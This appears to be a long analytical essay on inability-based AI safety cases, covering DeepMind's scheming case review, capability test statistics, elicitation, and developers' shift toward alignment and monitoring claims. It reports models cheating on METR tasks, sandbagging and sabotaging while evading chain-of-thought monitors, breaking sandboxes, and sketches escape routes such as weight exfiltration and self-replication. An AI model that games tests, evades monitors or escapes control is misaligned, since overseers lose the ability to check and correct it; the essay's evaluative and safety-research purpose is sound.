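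Other researchers have designed inability arguments for AI systems that scheme, or secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) separates inability to scheme from inability to cause harm. Google DeepMind published a scheming inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), the company argued that a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. Tests on proxy tasks suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. The reviewers spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the case, and their findings are a good test of the premises that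 any inability argument needs.

### Is the step necessary or only usual?

The reviewers looked for severe harms that had happened without great stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Staff at both companies had access to a powerful system, and the ordinary checks failed without anyone having to hide anything. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had not established that severe harm requires top human-level stealth.

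The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the broadest wording of DeepMind's claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its losses fell short of $1 billion, the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents from which people recovered, so they show that a very expensive incident doesn't require stealth, but not that a system could permanently escape human control without it. A step can be necessary for catastrophic loss of control but not for lesser harms, so developers have to say exactly which outcome they are ruling out.

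DeepMind's evidence that situational awareness is necessary had a similar weakness. The reviewers found that one of the two works DeepMind cited supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but does not determine how much. The other also discusses ways AI training can go wrong without situational awareness.

Stix and colleagues found that researchers haven't agreed on which capabilities loss of control requires, or on which smaller abilities make up each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives only a broad list: hiding behaviour from overseers, planning and acting independently in complex environments, and evading attempts to regain control.

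Some steps are necessary by definition. For a model's weights to leave the developer's servers, the file has to get out somehow. But "get the file out" covers so many methods that a test of it would have to be very broad. "Find a password in this folder" is easy to test, but a model could escape without doing it. Red teams often have to choose between a step they are sure is necessary and one they can test properly.

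The bound can include doubt about whether a step is necessary. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model can do the file transfer and a 3% chance that some version of the route avoids it. The bound for that route is then 4%. Most of that comes from doubt about whether the transfer is necessary, which testing whether the model can do the transfer would not reduce.

### Are any routes missing?

Goemans and colleagues call the uncertainty about whether a safety analysis is complete "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some routes to harm. They ask only that the red team be about as good at finding these routes as whoever might use them. If that might be the AI system itself, developers could test how well it plans. A system that plans much worse than the red team probably won't find a route that the red team missed.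 This test doesn't help against accidents, because a system can take a harmful sequence of actions that nobody planned.

Testers can also shorten the list by testing only the easiest routes. If every unlisted route is harder than a listed one that the model can't complete, the model can't complete the unlisted routes either. But testers need to know what is easy for the model, which may be very different from what is easy for people. A model might struggle with a simple web form and still find a software flaw that most programmers would miss. Ranking routes by the human skill they require could therefore leave out the one that is easiest for the model.

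A safer method is to look for steps that all routes share. For example, any AI system that stays out of human control for long needs computers to run on. If testers could show that a model can't obtain or keep computers, they would cover many routes that nobody has thought of. But that step would have to include computers that people willingly provide, which again makes it hard to test.

Some allowance for missed routes to catastrophe always remains. Nobody can measure it, because we have no record of how often experts miss a route that an AI system then takes. This is the base-rate problem again, but the unknown is smaller than the whole probability of catastrophe, because it covers only routes that everyone missed and that this particular model can complete. Most people would make the allowance very small for a weak model. Somebody who sets it at 5% gets a limit of 8.5% in the example,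 whatever the tests show, and would learn more from a better list of routes than from better tests.

### Is the proxy task too hard?

A proxy task should be no harder than the real step it stands in for, and should require no abilities that the step doesn't. To find out whether a system could support itself on the internet, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. A system that can't is unlikely to run a profitable business online, though it might earn money in a way that doesn't require an account.

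DeepMind's tests met this standard less well. DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but the reviewers found that nine were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model that understood its situation could still fail because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly, and for that model the proxy would be harder than the step it stands in for.

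A real step can also be easier than its proxy because of the software around the model. The reviewers note that a model in use may have memory of earlier sessions, documents and tools that it lacked in the test. Its instructions may also include where it is running, so it wouldn't need to work that out. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the behaviour these tests measured, but only weak evidence that it lacked situational awareness in real use. They reached the same verdict on stealth, where only two of the five tests provided much useful evidence.

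Testers can allow for differences between the test and reality by building in what Clymer and colleagues call a margin of safety. They break a dangerous task into parts, or make easier versions of it, and test the model on those. Small differences matter less if the model can't do even a much simplified version, but if it fails only the hardest version, a better tool or a helpful document could be enough for it to succeed. The AI Security Institute also thinks confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's scores approach the danger threshold.

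### Criticism from safety engineering

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and some specialists in the field think AI researchers use the name without following enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that most AI safety cases are about whether a finished model is safe to release. An airliner, they argue, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, not just because it didn't crash in test flights. For a language model, such decisions would include what data to train it on.

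In their cyber template, Goemans and colleagues directly support the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence of monitoring and emergency plans. Feakins and colleagues also object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. The gap is real, because good monitoring may show that a developer would notice a new kind of attack, but not that the developer would notice it in time. Goemans and colleagues list late detection as a weakness but don't resolve it.

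The review of DeepMind's case contains many of the same complaints. DeepMind didn't define severe harm, say exactly which system it was assessing, or explain how much confidence the decision required. Safety engineers often want evidence that a failure capable of severe harm has a probability of about one in a billion. The reviewers say no known method can establish this just by observing a system's behaviour, even for conventional software.

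These criticisms are fair if a company uses such a document to justify releasing a model. But the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used this one for that purpose or published it as research. They also praise the document as unusually explicit and say that its gaps reflect the state of the field. The AI Security Institute describes the cyber template as a proof of concept, and says a full safety case would also cover things like an organisation's safety culture and staff training.

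None of this affects the logic of the upper bound. Feakins and colleagues describe removing a hazard as the first line of defence in risk management, and a model that can't perform a necessary step comes close to that. But engineers remove a hazard on purpose and know what keeps it away. AI developers usually discover by testing that a model lacks an ability, and they may be trying to add it. The reviewers note that planning, creativity and situational awareness make a product more useful. DeepMind expected its argument to cover immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers found no measurable condition that would show when it had expired.

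Clymer and colleagues proposed that an independent team write a "risk case" against each system, so that regulators hear both sides. Feakins and colleagues, the York group, object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. This objection is less convincing than their others, because the reviewers of DeepMind's document set out to show that the system was not safe and wrote three cases against the company's argument. This was a single exercise, but it exposed some of the weaknesses in the premises about stealth and proxy tasks.

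Buhl and colleagues acknowledge an older complaint that safety cases can create a false sense of security. They also say that there is little empirical evidence about how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### Is the list of steps speculative too?

A sceptic can reply that an inability argument still relies on guesswork, but about how a catastrophe could happen instead of how likely it is. Nobody has seen an AI system take any of these routes to catastrophe, so the red team had to imagine them. She may ask why a government should rely on an invented list of routes if it shouldn't rely on an invented probability.

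The list is speculative, but some mistakes in it matter more than others. Suppose the red team in the example adds a far-fetched route, in which the model hypnotises its operators by making their screens flicker, and gives it a 0.1% chance. The upper limit rises from 3.5% to 3.6% but is still valid, and the only other effect is the time spent on testing. Now suppose the red team leaves out a real route whose weakest step the model has a 40% chance of managing. The correct limit is 43.5%, so the published figure is wrong unless the allowance was very large. While models fail the tests, then, a list can include many far-fetched routes and still support the conclusion, as long as it doesn't omit a route that works.

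Speculation about what a route requires is much more dangerous. Suppose the red team decides that the model would also need an employee's help to escape, and gives it a 0.1% chance of being able to win one over. The weakest step on that route falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the total falls from 3.5% to 2.6%. If the model could escape without anyone's help, the developer has lowered its reported limit without making anything safer. DeepMind took this kind of risk when it assumed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Red teams should freely include far-fetched routes but demand good evidence before they call a step necessary.

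An imperfect list can still be good enough to use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that isn't strictly true but is true enough for the decision at hand. A list with some absurd routes may be true enough for deciding whether to release a weak model, but one that treats an optional step as necessary may not be, even if everything else in it is realistic.

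The sceptic can still object to the priority testers give these routes and to restrictions based on the results. But if she thinks today's models are too limited to escape control, she should expect them to fail at some necessary step, and testing that step could show that they do.

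## How much does a failed capability test prove?

A model that can do a task may still fail a test of it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 models can get a very large file past a company's network controls. Testers give all 1,000 a task that a capable model passes 90% of the time and an incapable model never passes. The failures are then 50 capable models and all 500 incapable ones, so a model that fails still has a 50 in 550 chance, or about 9%, of being capable.

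The general formula uses two probabilities. The prior, p, is the chance that the model has the ability before anyone tests it, and s is the chance that a capable model passes the test:

P(capable, given that it failed) = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

The numerator is the share of models that are capable but fail the test, and the denominator is the share that fail it for any reason.

| Prior that the model is capable | After failing, if s is 50% | If s is 90% | If s is 99% |
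|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

The inability argument requires a prior for whether the model has the capability, though not one for catastrophe. In the invented example of three routes to harm, the model had a 1% chance of being able to move the file. If s is 90%, testers must start from a prior of about 9% to arrive at that 1%. Starting from 50% would give 9% for that step and raise the total for the three routes from 3.5% to about 11.6%.

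A sceptic and a worried researcher may start from different priors here too, but they have much more evidence than they do about extinction, because developers release new models every few months and testers can try each one on the same tasks.

### Where the prior comes from

Testers usually start from what they know about the previous model. When METR, an organisation that tests AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous. It saw no changes to the new model's design or training that would overturn that judgement. METR also measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is expected to complete half the time. The time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. METR based its conclusion that the risk was low on all of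 this evidence.

A record of failures can understate the next model's chance of success. If five models in a row have failed a task, Laplace's rule gives the sixth a 14% chance of success. The rule treats the models as interchangeable, but each is usually better than the last, and testers would see a run of failures even if the next model were about to succeed. Related tasks can give an earlier warning. If three successive models completed a simplified version of the task 5%, 30% and 80% of the time, the next one has a fair chance of completing the full version, even though all three failed it.

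Extrapolating from a past trend works only if the trend continues. METR studied internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. If the estimate is right, a tester who extrapolated from the older trend would set her priors for Anthropic's new models too low.

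She could also set them too high. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because their tasks are tidy and easy to mark. Using internal company figures, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. This is a good reason to doubt that a model that does well on tests can do a researcher's job. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because a model that usually fails may need to succeed only once.

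### What a few runs can establish

A model can behave differently each time it attempts a task, so testers repeat the task. If the model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, according to the same 95% bound used for inventions that never caused extinction. The bound falls to 3% after 100 straight failures and to 0.3% after 1,000.

Most tests use far fewer runs per task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, ran each task five times in each set of conditions. METR runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, and six in six with up to 39%. Both organisations combine results from many tasks to measure a model's general level,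 and a few runs per task are adequate for that. They did not design their tests to prove that a model cannot do a particular task.

Adding up runs across tasks can create false confidence. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the variation therefore comes from which task the model gets rather than from chance differences between runs. If a tester runs ten tasks six times each and every run fails, treating the 60 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 5% on the model's success rate. But if the model either can or can't do each task, the tester has only ten independent results, and the upper bound on the share of such tasks it can do is 26%.

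McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two separate runs, which rules out lucky successes. That rule is sensible for comparing models, but testers arguing that a model can't do a task need to know about them.

### Millions of attempts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a model succeeds at a step with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

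| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 10 test runs | In 1,000 test runs | In a million attempts after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | Over 99.9% | Practically certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | Practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |

No affordable test can rule out the success rates in the bottom two rows. To be 95% confident that a model had at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once in a million attempts, testers would need to see about 58 million failures and no successes.

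The calculation is too pessimistic for some steps. A model that lacks an ability altogether will keep failing for the same reason however many times it tries, as GPT-5 did on the tasks it always failed. Failed attempts may also alert people. A model that needs 10,000 attempts to get past a company's network controls will probably set off an alarm long before it succeeds, whereas one guessing at the weaknesses of thousands of unrelated websites may not. Testers therefore need to estimate how many attempts a model could make before somebody stopped it. That estimate depends partly on monitoring, so the inability argument also relies on control.

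### Weak elicitation

The 90% used for s so far was invented. In practice, s depends on how hard testers try to make the model succeed. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists ways to help a model succeed, including better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved results as much as training with five to 20 times more computing power would.

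McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of letting models work for longer. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The gains below are averages across all six.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
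| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The top two gains are large but uncertain. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and models varied so much that the margin of error is nearly as big as the gain. The two software benchmarks already allowed large budgets, which may be why more tokens added little. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving slightly when they reached the limit, so their best possible scores are unknown. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, so a fixed-budget test may miss more of a model's ability with each generation.

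Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when they didn't. A model trying to escape would often get that kind of feedback, for example by trying a stolen password and seeing whether it works. A test that allows one attempt and gives no feedback could therefore be harder than the same step in a real escape.

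More effort at elicitation doesn't always improve a model's results. In February 2026, METR compared the simple software it normally uses to run models with Claude Code and Codex, the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens with Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. But *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites older METR work on some AI agent tasks in which elicitation mattered much more than which version of the model the testers used. Testers can't tell in advance which of these findings will apply to a new task.

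### Tools that arrive after the test

The largest recent effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changes to the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. One setting let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed long conversations so that it could continue. With both settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first.

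OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a big difference between harnesses too. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That was 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness.

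These results give a rough idea of s for a real test. Astra could do nearly everything in the benchmark but scored only 62.7% with the standard harness. If s is about 63% and the prior is 90%, a failure leaves a 77% chance that the model is capable, compared with 47% if s is 90%. For GPT-5.6 Sol on that one game, s was apparently close to zero beyond the first level, so its failures there were almost no evidence that it lacked the capability.

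Changing a harness doesn't require training the model again. A developer can test a model, release it, and give it a better memory six months later, or a customer can build the improvement. Either way, the old test no longer describes what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues recommend watching public leaderboards for such improvements, though they note that people sometimes have reasons to keep them secret.

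### Tests that are too easy or too short

To argue that a model can't do something, testers need tasks that it fails. If it passes them all, they know only that its limit is above the hardest one. METR almost had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66.

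Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because METR usually pays skilled people to do them first to measure how long they take. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A threat model in which an AI system works undetected for weeks is far beyond that range, so a developer can't use these tests to show that the system would fail.

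Models may also detect that they are being tested, or perform below their ability during a test. Either would make a failure weaker evidence that they lack the capability.

### Three readings of one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the estimate depended on how METR counted cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the estimate in two other ways.

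| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same runs of the same model. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours (an invented threshold), the first reading would be below the threshold and the other two above it. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

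Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether the model can do a programmer's work honestly, but less sense when testing whether it could get round its operators' limits, because finding a forbidden way to the answer is part of that ability. The highest figure isn't right either, since copying an answer to a week-long task doesn't show that a model can do a week's work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. A separate test of whether the model can break out of its environment would be more useful than any of these ways of scoring a programming test.

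METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which together suggested that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. In terms of the formula, the test provided little evidence, so the conclusion depended mostly on the prior. The conclusion is reasonable, but it is weaker than one based on a clear failure, particularly because some of the supporting evidence came from the developer.

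### What a careful claim should report

Anyone who claims that a model can't perform a step should give readers enough information to judge s and apply their own prior. This includes at least the margin below the danger threshold, the effort put into elicitation, the number of runs and an expiry date. The example below uses invented results to show how a developer might report these for the file transfer.

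| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Margin | The model failed the full task and also a version with half the network controls switched off |
| Elicitation | Two testers spent six weeks on it; they tried three harnesses, trained the model on worked solutions, allowed 30 million tokens per run, and found no further gains from more tokens |
| Runs | 300 runs with no success, five on each of 60 different tasks |
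| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools |

A model's score should fall below the danger threshold by more than better elicitation could plausibly add. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and a similar gain would take a model from 20% to 60%, past a danger threshold of, say, 50%. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds because testers can't know every technique that others will use.

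For elicitation, McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish results across a range of token budgets instead of a single score, so readers can see whether the model had stopped improving or had run out of tokens. The number of different tasks matters as much as the number of runs. The 300 failures in the example would give an upper bound of 1% if all the runs were independent, but about 5% if only the 60 tasks were independent. Evaluators should also report how they scored cheating, as METR did.

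The claim needs an expiry date because it concerns a particular model with particular tools. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for one year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, and for further training that uses over 10% of the original computing power. Once either allowance runs out, the developer has to write a new safety case. If the gains came twice as fast as expected, the one-year allowance would run out in six months.

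A failed test can also go out of date quickly. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of Lab-Bench, a set of biology tasks published in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access. A developer who had relied on low scores in that test would have lost most of the margin between their model and human experts within two months.

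## What remains of the reply once models can take the steps?

In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities for irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests were enough, though much more capable models might need other kinds of argument. Around the start of 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which tests ways of controlling AI systems, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". By November 2026, perhaps a little later than he expected, these arguments had failed for some but not all of the steps that lead to loss of control.

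### Which steps can models take?

The clearest change is in breaking into computer networks. The AI Security Institute built a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average. Later models finished the whole attack in three of ten runs in April 2026 and in six of ten in May. The first complete run matters more to an inability argument than the improvement after it, because a model that finishes 30% of the time has a 97% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts. These results make it hard to claim that models can't carry out such an attack, though they don't prove that models would succeed against a real company, which may have staff who notice an intruder and shut it out.

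OpenAI no longer claims that its models cannot take these steps. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's tests and safeguards, the company stated that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

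Anthropic still maintains that Claude Mythos 5.2 can't conduct cyber operations "completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". Yet in one of the company's tests, the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's wording in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and asks what test result would have changed the company's mind. The question is fair, because a developer that defines the missing ability demandingly enough can keep claiming inability long after a model has become dangerous. Anthropic's definition requires the model to run the entire operation and adapt to keep its access, while OpenAI's requires it only to find and exploit flaws.

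The evidence on self-replication is less direct. Success on the AI Security Institute's component tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but the institute cautions that this doesn't show a model could copy itself in real conditions. Suppose self-replication has four components and a model has a 60% chance of managing each one. Its chance of managing all four would still be well above zero, at about 13% if the four chances were independent and 60% if the same skill decided all of them.

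The reply that models lack the ability has held up better for the full automation of AI research. After its verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reached a similar but less confident one on Mythos 5.2, writing that it was uncertain but thought full automation at Anthropic unlikely. The evidence it listed included the model solving a clear majority of a set of internal research tasks, which represent about a month of unpublished academic work. METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, which makes its verdict somewhat more reassuring about the released model.

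Anthropic also says its models can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But most participants said they could not have finished the task in time without the model.

| Step | Evidence in 2026 | Can developers still claim inability for the leading models? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a protected network | Complete simulated attacks; OpenAI's "Critical" rating | No, except under a demanding definition |
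| Self-replication | Over 60% success on component tasks | Not with confidence; real conditions are the main doubt |
| Fully automating AI research | METR thinks it unlikely for Mythos 5.2 | Yes, but less firmly than before |
| Developing a new biological weapon | Low feasibility scores | Yes, with some uncertainty |
| Doing any of these unnoticed | Mixed results when testers tell models to hide | Partly |

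If a model can't do something, that only blocks the routes to harm that require it. A model doesn't have to automate AI research to steal a password, copy its weights to another computer and keep running there. In the invented example of three routes to harm, the limit for the escape route was 1% because the model was very unlikely to be able to get the weights file past network controls. If a better model has at least a 90% chance of managing each step of that route, the limit rises to at least 90%, however poor the model is at research.

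### What developers rely on now

Anthropic's reasons for reassurance have changed across its risk reports. The *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued that the company's models from that summer posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe, partly because they could not reliably carry out complex sabotage and partly because they lacked dangerous goals. In February 2026, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 still claimed that the model could not undermine the company's assessment of its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers intend. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, relied on the model's lack of dangerous, coherent goals and its limited ability to deceive.

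By August, only the first of the eight main claims about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was directly about inability: models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The next three are about the models' dispositions, for example that severe misalignment affecting much of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The fifth and sixth are that safeguards would probably, or at least somewhat probably, prevent catastrophic harm. The seventh is that Anthropic's list of threats is good enough, and the eighth is that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk.

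In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the document, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were false. The Less Wrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* also treats this claim as the most important. Anthropic's conclusion therefore still depends heavily on what models cannot do, but this now means being unable to break into a network or move a file unnoticed, rather than being unable to do so at all.

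Anthropic cites evidence that its models are bad at hiding their reasoning and disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and conceal them. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors, though not strong enough to overturn the argument. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the model's output than in that of earlier recent Claude models, which Help Net Security reports makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

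Anthropic has also had trouble measuring ordinary capabilities. In August it said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased system, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Anthropic has only slightly raised its overall assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, changed the rating from "very low" to "low". The company attributed this to uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to a newly discovered ability. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept the "low" rating and separately argued that the model remained far from substituting for the company's researchers. Anthropic thus still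 uses inability as its main argument about automated research, but only as part of its argument about misalignment.

OpenAI relies even less on what its models cannot do. It calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour by Astra and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out layers of defence for each stage of a model's life. Sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, contain models during research. Alignment tests and close monitoring follow when staff begin to use a model, and further protections apply when the public begins to use it.

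Monitoring works only if the monitors can see what the model is doing. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. OpenAI stresses that these results mostly come from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. It also acknowledges that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove a model is reliable in every setting.

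Google DeepMind's 2025 document on Gemini 2.5 Pro relied more exclusively than the other two on what the model could not do, but its scope was only four months, so it offers no assurance about models released in the second half of 2026.

Shlegeris was therefore broadly right about the direction. OpenAI and Anthropic now say that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe because they are mostly well behaved and closely watched. That may be true, but it differs from the argument that made base rates unnecessary, which was that models could not take the steps to a catastrophe.

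### From ability to harm

If a route to harm requires an ability, the chance of harm by that route is the chance that the model has the ability, multiplied by the chance of harm if it does:

P(harm) = P(able) × P(harm | able)

With a weak model, P(able) is so small that the chance of harm is small whatever the value of P(harm | able). Once P(able) is close to 100%, the chance of harm is almost equal to P(harm | able). No model has caused a catastrophe by any route, so nobody has an observed frequency for P(harm | able) either, and the sceptics' objection about missing base rates applies to it in full.

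Anthropic tries to make the number manageable by splitting it into how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would be expected to do, and what share of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only to someone who can measure the parts. The example below makes a similar split for one capable model over a year, with invented numbers. Each answer assumes a yes to the question above it.

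| Question | Confident person | Worried person | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model seriously try to escape? | 1% | 20% | Its behaviour in tests and in use |
| Will safeguards fail to stop it? | 5% | 50% | Exercises in which red teams attack the safeguards |
| Will people fail to regain control before a catastrophe? | 10% | 50% | Very little |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.005% | 5% | |

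The two people disagree by a factor of 1,000. If they agreed on the first two questions after seeing test results, they would disagree only by a factor of five. That gap would come from the third question, on which there is hardly any experience.

The answer to the second question also depends on how the model makes its attempt. Safeguards that stop 95% of clumsy attempts may stop far fewer attempts by a model that waits for a good opportunity. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Anthropic's claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment. If a model were misaligned in much of its behaviour and nobody had noticed, Anthropic's checks would already have failed once, so the company would have less reason to trust them.

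A better-behaved model can also be riskier. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model to date and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, a combination the Institute for Security and Technology discusses in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Both can be true because if a new model tries something dangerous half as often as the old one, but each attempt is ten times as likely to succeed, the risk is five times as high.

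One substitute for a base rate is to assume the worst about the model's intentions. In a control evaluation, testers suppose that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards and find out whether it could. Human red teams devise strategies for the model, and testers see whether it can carry them out. Shlegeris compares this to security in a bank, where the manager arranges things so that a thieving teller would find it hard to steal much, rather than estimating how many tellers are thieves. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that with this approach the safety argument changes to "the AI cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard".

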